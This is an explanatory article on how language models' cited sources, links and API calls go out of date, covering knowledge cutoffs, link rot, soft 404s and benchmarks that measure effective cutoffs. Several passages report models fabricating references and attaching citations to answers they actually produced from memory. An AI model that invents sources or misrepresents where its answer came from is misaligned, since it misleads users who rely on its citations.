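# How quickly the sources, tools and APIs that language models cite go out of date

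## Knowledge cutoffs, references and the ways a reference can be wrong

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. ChatGPT and the coding assistants that programmers use run on such models. At some point the developers stop adding documents to the collection. The web pages, papers and software in it go on changing, while the model stays as training left it. Developers usually publish a date for the end of the training data, or for the end of the period that the model covers reliably, and that date is the model's reported cutoff. (The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of some kind of material when tested, can be different.)

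A reference is anything a model points a reader to, such as a web address, a paper, a software package or a function to call. A package is a bundle of code that somebody publishes for others to install. SciPy and NumPy are packages for scientific computing in the programming language Python. Maintainers release a package in numbered versions, such as SciPy 1.12.0 and SciPy 1.13.0, and each version may add, change or remove functions. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a package or an online service offers to other programs, along with each function's name and expected inputs. A programmer who writes `scipy.histogram(data)` is making an API call, which runs a function that counts how many numbers fall in each of several ranges.

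### How a model comes to name a source

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model's parametric memory is whatever it can produce from those weights without looking anything up. It writes a web address the way it writes a sentence, a few characters at a time, each a likely continuation of the last, because the weights hold no list of addresses or papers. If the address appeared often in the training text, the model will usually get it right. For a rarer page, it may get the site and general pattern right but still write an address that leads nowhere.

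*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reviews several studies of made-up academic references. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that ChatGPT's fabricated references always paired real journals with nonexistent article titles. Agrawal and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent author lists for fabricated papers but accurate ones for real papers.

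The other route is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a store of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. The model can then copy an address instead of recalling one. If a system may cite only documents from a fixed collection, it cannot invent an address. Commercial products are less restricted, and Rao and colleagues warn that they may still write addresses from the model's memory with search switched on. Even a genuine retrieved source may have had little to do with the answer. Wallat and colleagues, in another study from the same review, found that for up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers, the model had answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match.

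Retrieved text can also contradict what a model learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in programming, where the retrieved documentation describes a new version of a function but the weights make the model more likely to use the old one. One of its example update notices concerns `scipy.histogram`, which illustrates every kind of failure well.

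### One function call and five ways to be wrong

Suppose a user asks how to make a histogram in Python, and the model recommends `scipy.histogram` with a link to a page of SciPy's documentation. The function's history is real.

SciPy builds on NumPy, and for years its start-up code imported everything in NumPy's main namespace (the functions called directly through the package's name, such as `numpy.histogram`). `scipy.histogram` was therefore NumPy's own function under a second name. In June 2019 a SciPy developer, Eric Larson, proposed deprecating these duplicates, with a warning to users in version 1.4.0 and removal in 1.6.0. Gommers (2019), in *Deprecation of NumPy functions in SciPy root namespace*, preferred to wait until version 2.0 to remove them, partly because people don't read deprecation warnings anyway. According to the SciPy 1.4.0 release notes, the functions would stay available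 throughout the 1.x series and be removed in 2.0.0, as Gommers preferred.

SciPy's maintainers removed them in version 1.12.0, so anyone using that version or a later one who follows the model's advice gets an error. This is an example of a removed software call. The code was correct when people wrote it, and even a model that had learned the 1.4.0 release notes perfectly would have the removal date wrong. The call still works on older installations, so whether the reference is wrong depends on the user's version as well as the date. SciPy's release notes now go up to version 1.18.0.

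The fix is to call `numpy.histogram` directly, but that function has changed too. An old NumPy documentation page lists an input named `normed`, which the maintainers had deprecated in NumPy 1.6 and marked for removal. A model could switch to the right function and still use this outdated input.

A page can also change while its address stays the same, which is content drift. When SciPy 1.12.0 was released, the notes in the release email, SciPy's *ANN*, listed three expired deprecations but forgot the removal of `scipy.histogram`. The developers acknowledged the omission in the SciPy 1.13.0 notes and corrected the older page. The SciPy 1.12.0 notes on the web now list a fourth item, the removal of the NumPy functions, with `scipy.histogram` as the example. A model trained on the original text would not have learned of the removal from that source, yet a link to the page opens normally and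 shows the right answer. Drift helps the reader in this case, but it does harm when a page loses the passage that supported the model's claim.

Other sources stay online unchanged after they have been superseded or withdrawn. SciPy once had its own histogram function, `scipy.stats.histogram`, which was easy to confuse with NumPy's. One page for it carries a banner marking it as documentation for version 0.17.1. The page still opens and tells readers to use NumPy's function instead, but newer documentation has superseded it. The nearest equivalent for papers is withdrawal. Rao and colleagues mention a paper that its authors withdrew from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, after reviewers spotted AI-generated references in it. Anyone who cites that paper now is citing a withdrawn source, even if the title and address are correct.

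The simplest failure is a link that doesn't work. If SciPy's maintainers one day delete the documentation folder for version 0.17.1, every link into it will break. Those links would be stale, meaning that they once led to real pages, and the general process is called link rot.

Finally, the reference may never have existed. Documentation sites often build page addresses from the function's name in a fixed pattern, so a model can construct a likely address for a `scipy.histogram` page even if nobody ever published one. It is hard to tell whether anybody did. Larson believed that calling NumPy functions through SciPy was undocumented behaviour until a colleague found some documentation for it. Clearer cases come from outside software. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer was sanctioned for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. An invented reference can even come with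 a working link. Alkaissi and McFarlane, also in the review by Rao and colleagues, asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and got five papers that did not exist, with ID numbers from the medical literature database PubMed that belonged to unrelated papers.

### How to test a link

A program that checks a link starts with the site's name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into the numeric address of a server. If the lookup fails, there is no server to ask and no reply of any kind. Otherwise the server normally answers with a three-digit status code. The official list is IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, and a handful of its codes matter for references:

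- 200: success, and the server sends a page.
- 301 and 302: the page has moved, permanently or for now, and the server gives a new address. This is a redirect.
- 403: forbidden. The server refuses to send the page.
- 404: not found.
- 410: gone. According to MDN's *410 Gone*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, this code signals a loss that is probably permanent. Site owners who do not know whether it is permanent should use 404.

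A 404 error does not show whether a page ever existed, because deleted pages and invented addresses can both return it. Rao and colleagues therefore test links in two steps. First, they request only the status code from the server, or the full page if the server rejects that request. Timeouts, failed connections and every error code except 403 count as non-resolving. Second, they look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages. They class the link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as invented (their term is hallucinated) if it holds none. The archive is incomplete, so a failed link to a real page that it never captured will be classed as invented.

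They leave out 403 because academic publishers often block automated visitors. To check this, they used an automated browser to open 383 addresses that had returned 403, and judged 99.7% of them not dead. That figure is less certain than it looks, because about 84% of the 383 showed a paywall or some other barrier, which proves that the site is running but not that it still has the cited article. Google treats a 403 like a 404 and drops the page from its search index. That makes sense for a search engine, which can't use pages it can't read, but counting dead references that way would give far too high a number.

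Redirects are ambiguous too. Some lead to the same document at a new address, and others lead to the site's home page instead of the document.

A soft 404 is a page that displays a "not found" message although the server returns status 200, the code for success. Google lists causes such as a broken database connection or a missing script. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested for soft 404s by requesting a nonexistent page with a random 16-character name from each of about 1,500 sites. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned 200, so a status check would not catch an invented link to them. Only 42 of the 172 false successes were redirects to the home page, and an automatic labeller classified 28 of them as normal content. Requesting a second random page gives a better clue, since the two responses were nearly the same in 133 of 170 cases.

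A 200 response can also come with a captcha, a block notice or an empty page frame that fills in only after scripts run, as Zhang found. By automatic labels, 20.9% of the pages that returned 200 to a simple program lacked their main content. Many of those pages would look fine to a person with a browser, so the figure measures how unreliable the status check is rather than how many links are dead.

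### Which failures depend on time

| Failure | More common as time passes? | What a status check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dead address | Yes | 404, 410, no reply, or a soft 404 |
| Changed page | Yes | 200 |
| Superseded or withdrawn source | Yes | Usually 200 |
| Removed software call | Yes, in steps, as users upgrade | Nothing; someone has to run the code |
| Reference that never existed | No, wrong from the start | Usually 404 or no reply, sometimes 200 |

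Any estimate of how quickly a model's references go bad has to count references that never existed (the last row) separately from the others. Suppose that ten out of a hundred references never existed. Those ten are wrong from the day the model comes out. The other ninety were right once, but some of them fail each year, so the total rises from ten. A single measurement of, say, twenty bad references could come from a model that invents a lot or from one that is merely old. A fresher search index helps a lot with stale links but little with made-up addresses.

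Some of a model's once-correct references are already out of date on its cutoff day, because the model learned them from text that may have been written many years earlier. Gommers's email mentions that a colleague had found a number of real uses of NumPy functions through SciPy, and such code stays online long after the function has been removed. A model with a reported cutoff later than SciPy 1.12.0 can still recommend `scipy.histogram`, because its training text includes the old examples along with the notice of removal.

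Fabrication also depends partly on time. The number of made-up references in an old answer stays fixed, but new answers may contain more of them as people ask about newer topics. Rao and colleagues cite a survey by Huang and colleagues that lists recently published content among the gaps in knowledge that lead models to fabricate. A model without search has nothing to recall about a package released after its cutoff, so any function it names is a guess.

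## How far a model's knowledge lags behind its stated cutoff

Counting from a model's reported cutoff underestimates how out of date it is on many of the things it refers to. By that count, a model with a June 2026 cutoff is six months behind in December 2026. But models tend to know less about the last months before the cutoff than about earlier ones, probably because little has yet been written about them when the training data is collected. And where a page changes over time, the version a model has learned best can be years older than the newest version in its training data.

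### Finding the date that a model's text comes from

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff in *Dated Data*. They define it separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. Their method works without access to the training data, using only the probabilities that the model gives to text.

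A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number for a whole passage:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the ones before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A low value means the model predicts the passage well, often because it was trained on the same or very similar text.

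The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the 5,000 Wikipedia articles with the most edits, and collect each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. Sometimes an article turns into a redirect page for a month, and this step stops such oddities from distorting the average.
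4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the model's lowest month is 0 and its highest is 1. Raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
5. Take the lowest month as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method works because most of an article stays the same from month to month while a few details change, such as the mayor's name and the population in an article on a city. A model trained mostly on 2019 copies will assign the highest probability to the 2019 mayor's name. The low point is often a shallow dip, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates.

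The method gave a date of around March 2020 for three older models (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia). This was the expected result, because they had trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Larger and smaller versions of Pythia gave the same date. In a separate check on three newer models, 100 articles gave the same result as 5,000.

### Why a model with a 2023 copy of Wikipedia matched 2019

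The newer models matched their stated cutoffs less closely. The training data for RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA models, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on the version from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents, kept those that differed by less than 20% from a monthly version of the article, and assigned each to the month it matched best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023.

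Much of the old text in training data comes from web crawls. Most model developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically releases a new collection of web pages, called a dump. A dump's date is when the crawler fetched the pages, which may be long after they were written. Other websites republish Wikipedia articles without updating them, so a 2023 dump contains versions going back to 2016. A developer who adds a recent dump to make a model more current also adds a lot of old text.

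The other cause is near-duplicates. Developers try to remove repeated documents before training, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly. C4, a widely used collection built from one 2019 dump, was meant to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. Elsewhere they found copies that differed only in their citation numbers. Old versions therefore pile up in the training data, while the official 2023 copy typically appears once.

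FalconRW's developers excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from its training data. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was still lowest for versions from around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

The Pile-based models avoided the problem partly because the Pile's makers chose to include its Wikipedia data three times. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats lost its sharp low point and had an earlier effective cutoff. Deliberately repeating the newest version therefore seems to help, and removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older.

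The lag of several years applies to pages that people keep revising. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Newspaper articles rarely change after publication, so there are no old versions mixed in with the current one. Perplexity on these articles started to rise in early 2020, when the crawls in the Pile end, and the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one. Among the references that models cite, published papers are like news articles, whereas software documentation is more like Wikipedia, with old copies and old examples scattered over other sites.

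*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extends the Wikipedia test to five more models. It also reports how four versions of OLMo 2, an open model with data up to about 2023, answered questions about 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were made up, and others were real but out of date.

### Measuring cutoffs with questions about dated events

The perplexity test cannot be run on most commercial models because their developers do not release the necessary probabilities. The alternative is to ask a model about events from successive months and see where its answers get worse.

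*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for finance with 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in English about the US market and half are in Chinese about the Chinese market. One question asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close, which nobody could have worked out beforehand. The model answers each question three times without search, choosing from four options, so guessing scores 25%.

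The researchers first test whether accuracy falls at all over the period. If it does, they fit a line with three parts to the monthly scores, consisting of a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. During the decline, the fitted accuracy in month t is

low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

where S is the last month of the high plateau and B is the first month of the low one. A program tries every allowed pair of months and keeps the pair that fits the scores best. Li and colleagues call B the boundary. They then repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamplings of the questions to see how far B moves.

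The table compares the boundaries that Li and colleagues measured with the dates that developers publish.

| Model | Release | Developer's knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months later |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | None |
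| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | Not found | June 2026 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Not found | March 2026 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Not found | April 2025 | – |

All five knowledge boundaries that can be compared with a developer's stated cutoff fall on or after it, and OpenAI's stated cutoffs look cautious. This evidence suggests that developers do not overstate how recent their models' knowledge is. When a developer publishes no cutoff, users have only the release date to go by, which for Qwen3.5-397B is ten months after the boundary.

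The boundary, though, is the month in which the decline ends. For the four models whose starting months Li and colleagues list, the decline began three to eight months earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best on events up to October 2025, and its performance then fell steadily for events up to June 2026. In December 2026, it would be six months past the developer's stated cutoff but fourteen months past the last month for which it performed at its best.

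Claude Haiku 4.5 scored not far above guessing even before its cutoff. It answered 37.0% of the January 2025 questions correctly and 27.2% of the February ones. GPT-6 Astra was much more accurate at first, but its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points between the first four and the last four months of its test period. Older Qwen2.5 models, which came out before any of those months, lost only about 4 points on the same questions, so harder questions in the later months explain little of Astra's fall.

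### Why other tests give earlier dates

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier group of models and found larger gaps. They used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, which they picked by hand from about 8,400 that a language model had drafted. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for changepoints, meaning dates at which the average score drops abruptly. Unlike FinCutBench's fit, it can find more than one per model.

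Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its own cutoff. These are some of their results:

| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gives | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
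| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, has the widest disagreement. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the official cutoff. It then declined to answer only 32% of the later questions, so most of what it wrote about later events was wrong. Asking the model for its cutoff would have been no help, since it was off by almost three years from OpenAI's date. (*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) treats the date a model gives, the developer's date and the measured date as separate quantities for this kind of reason.)

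Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell in two stages, from 1.25 for the period up to February 2023 to 0.93 from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023, with a smaller amount of newer material added later. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, have a first drop on either February 19 or 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same two weeks. A shared cause is more plausible, either in the web text they all use or in the questions themselves.

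The two benchmarks tested different models and also count answers differently. LLMLagBench tells the model to write "I don't know" if it does not know, while FinCutBench's main test forces it to choose an answer. On questions from January to September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when Li and colleagues forced it to choose. When they let it abstain, it did so 96.4% of the time and got 3.5% of all the questions right. A test that allows abstentions will probably give such a model an earlier cutoff than a forced-choice test would, even though the model's weights are the same.

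Jia (2026) used a third method in *HindsightBench*, giving a model only a date and asking it 20 times which way the market went next. Jia defines the effective cutoff as the last month in which the model's rate of recalling an outcome stays above 10%. Seven models had both a measurable cutoff and an official one. The measured cutoff was three to eight months before the official date for five of them, matched it for one and was a month after it for the other. For GPT-5.5, the measured cutoff was June 2025 and the official one was December 2025.

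Jia's test puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024, four months before Anthropic's stated date, while FinCutBench matches the stated date exactly. The two results are compatible, because when Li and colleagues resampled their questions, the middle 90% of the estimated cutoffs for this model ran from July 2024 to April 2025. Any single measured date can be several months off for a model with a weak memory of recent events.

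A model may also know about some events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the November 15 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). This may have been a good guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October. The researchers recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the official cutoff. They regard the release date as the only firm limit, provided nobody adds newer facts through the model's instructions.

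### Why worse forecasts do not mean worse recall

Other researchers have measured ageing by asking models to predict the news. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a benchmark called Daily Oracle, in which a language model turns each day's news articles into questions that somebody could have asked beforehand, such as what the starting price of the Google Pixel 8a would be as of May 2024. They tested models on 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

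Over that period, average accuracy on the true/false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, about what random guessing would get. Dai and colleagues report this as a drop of 21.55% relative to the starting accuracy, which is about 14 percentage points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a relative drop of 11.33%, or just under 7 points.

A model can recall an answer from before its cutoff if the answer was in its training data, but it has to guess later answers from what it knows about the past. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.23% per year before its April 2023 cutoff and by 18.54% per year after it. The slower decline before the cutoff fits FinCutBench's finding that models know less and less about the months leading up to their cutoff. Dai and colleagues also think the training data contains too little recent news.

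Forecasting accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a year in which events are harder to predict. To separate the effect of memory from other causes, Li and colleagues tested models on the earnings of 50 large US companies in two ways. In one test, the model had to state a past quarter's earnings per share from memory. In the other, it received the company's financial reports up to the day before the quarter began and had to predict the result.

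GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell from 87.33% to 31.33% when the results came out after the model's boundary. Its average forecast error also roughly doubled, but the later quarters were harder to predict. The forecasts of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, got worse by nearly the same amount, as did simple rules such as repeating the figure from a year earlier. Relative to the older model, neither Sol's forecasting nor that of the other three models in the experiment got significantly worse.

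Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of Daily Oracle's true/false questions correctly by using shortcuts in how the questions were made. They also estimated, admittedly by subjective judgment, that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as one asking whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

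A model without search has to recall a page's address or a function's name, and however good it is at prediction, it cannot work out what people have published since it was trained. The drops of 21.55% and 11.33% therefore don't show what share of a model's references go out of date over five years.

In Daily Oracle, Dai and colleagues let models read five relevant news articles before answering, all dated at least a day before the event. Newer articles clearly helped Mixtral-8x7B, but accuracy still declined over the years. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Giving models the article that contained the answer raised accuracy to around 90%, but most still did slightly worse on newer articles.

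Dai and colleagues conclude that the models read new text less well because their knowledge of the world and its language was out of date. That is possible, but a change in the articles or questions over time could produce the same pattern. Most of the models tested were also small by current standards, and every cutoff date their developers gave was July 2024 or earlier.

### One model, many cutoffs

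A model's effective cutoff depends on the subject. Li and colleagues fitted separate cutoffs for four kinds of financial information. Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff was March 2026 for movements of whole markets, June 2026 for industry and supply-chain news, and August 2026 for economic data and policy. August was the latest month the fit allowed, so the real date could be later. The researchers detected no decline for the price moves of individual shares and funds, probably because the model never learned such details.

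A few developers publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Google gives March 2026 as Gemini 3.8 Flash's general cutoff but says that coverage of some subjects stops at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists July 2025 as the end of the training data and February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge. Someone who took the later date as the model's cutoff would overestimate how recent its reliable knowledge is by five months.

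A model can know more about one subject than another and still have less recent knowledge of it. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 64.4% of the English questions about the US market correctly, compared with 54.4% of the Chinese questions about the Chinese market, but its boundary for the US questions was March 2026, three months earlier than for the Chinese ones. Models also lag on software, recommending package versions released 9 to 31 months before their cutoffs.

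Models know less about some countries than others, even for events before their cutoffs. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events since 2015, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for 2023 to 2025, as the models' cutoffs would suggest. But even for events before 2023, which all nine models should have covered, accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower for some countries than for the United States. The models generally did better on richer countries.

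A newer model does little to fill gaps in knowledge of older events. GPT-4.1, which has a later cutoff than GPT-4o, beat it by 14 points across all the events but by only 2 points on those before 2023, so the later cutoff had mostly added knowledge of recent events.

Almeida and colleagues took their events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and tried to download the news stories and other pages that Wikipedia cites for them. Many of those pages were gone or blocked automated downloads, and the researchers got sources for 17,370 of about 21,000 events.

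## How fast web pages disappear

Some of the pages that Almeida and colleagues looked for had disappeared, and published estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Three 2024 estimates of the loss were 38%, about 65% and 66.5%, while an older rule of thumb was that the average page lasts 44 days. Much of the difference comes from how each group of researchers defined a page and a loss.

### Survival curves, death rates and half-lives

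Take a group of pages that somebody recorded at one time. Their survival curve, S(t), is the share that still open t years later. It starts at 1 and falls. The hazard is the rate at which the surviving pages die:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Here S′(t) is the slope of the curve at time t. Dividing by S(t) gives the rate of loss relative to the pages that still exist. If 100 of 1,000 pages disappear in the first year and 90 of the remaining 900 disappear in the second, the hazard is the same in both years.

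With a constant hazard h, the survival curve is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

and the half-life, the time after which half of the pages are gone, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. Some authors write the same curve with a yearly loss r, as S(t) = (1 − r)^t. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) does this for the sites where institutions keep their research papers, and arrives at a loss of 1.07% a year. At that rate, half of the sites would still be running after 64 years. Individual pages go much faster.

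If the hazard changes with age, a group still has a half-life, but the number is a poor guide to what happens next. A group might lose half of its pages in three years and then take twenty to lose half of the rest. A more useful figure for comparing groups of different ages is the average hazard up to time t:

average hazard = −ln S(t) / t

With a constant death rate it comes out the same at every age.

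### A million pages from Common Crawl

The 38% comes from *When Online Content Disappears*, a 2024 study by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The researchers drew a random sample of roughly 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all. They used the March/April crawl where there was one and the nearest available crawl otherwise, but didn't list the exceptions. All the pages existed when they were crawled, and the researchers tested them between October 12 and November 6, 2023. Pages from the 2023 crawl had therefore had about half a year to disappear, those from 2022 about a year and a half, and those from 2013 about ten and a half years.

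A page counted as gone if its domain was missing from DNS or if the server returned 204 (no content), 400 (bad request), 404, 410, or one of the server errors 500, 501, 502, 503 and 523. Everything else counted as accessible, including 403 refusals, soft 404s and timeouts unrelated to DNS. The researchers retried failures, first with headers that imitate a browser and later with a longer time limit. They describe the result as the most conservative estimate possible.

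By this measure, 8% of pages from 2023 were gone, along with 15% from 2022, 22% from 2021, 27% from 2020 and 38% from 2013. Across all eleven years, 25% were gone. Of all pages, 16% were missing from sites that still worked, and 9% were on domains that no longer worked.

In Chapekis and colleagues' chart of the years in between, 32% of pages from 2019 had disappeared, compared with only 26% of pages from 2017. Losses in a single group of pages would hardly fall over time like this. The chart combines eleven separate groups, each tested once, and the crawls of different years may have picked up different mixtures of sites. It therefore only approximates a survival curve.

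Survival is also measured from the date of the crawl, so a page in the 2013 crawl may already have been ten years old. Most pages that lasted only a few days were never crawled. This makes the data less useful for estimating how long a new page will last, but fairly well suited to language models, because so much of what they learn comes from the same crawls.

Links on pages that people maintain are less likely to be dead. In the same study, 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia were dead, as were 6% of links on government pages and 5% of outside links on news pages. Those pages were all online in spring 2023, and many of their links were probably recent.

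### The Old Dominion study and its short lifespans

Researchers at Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, sampled 27.3 million addresses that the Archive had first captured between 1996 and 2021. They requested each one in June 2023 and followed the ones that redirected in September. According to the preliminary results in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), only 35.3% led to a working page, while 25.1% returned an error in the 400s and 39.6% failed in some other way, such as a missing domain or a connection that timed out.

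In the study's best-known figures, the median page lasted 2.3 years, the median home page 8.8 years and the median deeper page (any address with something after the site's name) only 1.3 years. These figures don't support a half-life reading, in which half of all deeper pages would vanish within about sixteen months.

The researchers measured a page's lifespan from the Archive's first successful capture to the first failure after its last successful capture. Pages that were still open had no such failure, so their lifespans couldn't be measured. The researchers also excluded 6.4 million addresses with a single capture and 2.3 million that had never returned a success code to the crawler. That left 7.4 million dead pages, about 27% of the sample. The median lifespan of 2.3 years therefore applies only to pages that had died by 2023.

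In Pew's study, Chapekis and colleagues also followed 4.8 million tweets from spring 2023. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days, but 82% of all the tweets were still public when the study ended. It would therefore be badly wrong to give tweets a half-life of six days.

There is a standard way to include pages that haven't died yet, the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

S(t) = the product, over every age tᵢ up to t at which pages died, of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

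In this formula, dᵢ is the number of pages that died at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still alive and under observation just before that age. A page that was still alive when the researchers last saw it counts in nᵢ up to that age, which keeps the curve higher. The Old Dominion team applied this estimator to the same 7.4 million dead pages, and got half-lives of 9 years for home pages, 1 year for deeper pages and about 2 years overall. Because nᵢ then includes no surviving pages, the curve has to fall to zero, however many pages in the full sample are alive.

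In the same study, about 40% of both home pages and deeper pages first captured between 2012 and 2021 were still live in 2023. The gap between 9 years and 1 year describes when the dead pages disappeared, so it is a poor guide to how many of each kind survive.

Measuring lifespans only from pages that have already died can make newer pages look more fragile than they are. The conference poster *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, 6 to 7 years for the early 2000s, and 6 months to 3 years for 2003 to 2021. Newer pages may be less durable, but a page first captured in 2018 and dead by 2023 cannot have lasted much more than five years. Counting only dead pages would therefore give short lifespans for recent years even if the web had not changed.

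Other errors make pages seem to last longer than they did. If the Archive's crawler did not return to a page for years, the page's recorded disappearance is later than the real one. Many of the addresses with one capture may also have been very short-lived, in which case leaving them out lengthens the median. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of 18 years of the archived German web, likewise counts only addresses that disappeared during the period, so its distribution of ages leaves out those that survived.

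In the Old Dominion sample, only the groups first captured in 2020 and 2021 had more than half of their addresses alive in 2023. That gives a rough half-life of three or four years for the whole sample, which is longer than 2.3 years but much shorter than anything in Pew's data.

### Why one study finds 38% and another 65%

Pew's 38% covers pages from 2013 alone, while the Old Dominion study's 65% covers addresses going back to 1996. A fairer comparison is between Pew's pages from 2013 to 2023, of which 25% were gone, and the Old Dominion addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021, of which about 60% were gone. Both teams tested in 2023, and the gap is still about 35 percentage points.

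The third figure, 66.5%, measures lost links rather than vanished pages. Stox's *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years* used the index of Ahrefs, a company that crawls the web for marketers, to count links pointing to about two million websites since January 2013. A link could count as lost when it vanished from the page that contained it. For 34.2% of the lost links, that page still existed and its owner had only removed the link. For about 52% of the lost links, or 39% of all the links, the page had dropped out of the index or returned "not found", though some of the dropped pages may still be online. A model's dead reference is different because the page it points to is gone.

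That leaves Pew and Old Dominion, which drew very different samples. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Old Dominion sample was built. The researchers began with an index that holds every 6,000th line of the Archive's full list of captures, so pages with many captures were more likely to be included. They then cut back the most popular sites, reducing Yahoo, for example, from 456,900 addresses to 489. For most years they also removed 90% of the sites with only one address, and for the years up to 2002 they added home pages to fill out the sample. They acknowledge that no sample can represent the whole web.

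Sampling fewer pages from big sites probably raises the share of dead links, because small sites are more likely to close altogether and then make up more of the sample. In the Old Dominion sample, 22% of addresses were on domains that no longer resolved, whereas 9% of Pew's pages were on dead domains of any kind. Pew's pages had also all existed when the crawler fetched them, while 11% of the Old Dominion addresses had never returned a 200 code in any capture. Some of those may always have been redirects, but others may never have led to a page.

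Another difference is that Pew counted pages that returned a 403 refusal or timed out as live, while Old Dominion counted them as dead. Refusals are now common. When Zhang requested 4,795 cited pages in October 2026, 25.7% returned a 401, 403 or 429 code. But refusals probably explain only a little of the gap between the two studies, because 86% of the redirecting addresses in the Old Dominion sample that ended in an error in the 400s ended in a 404.

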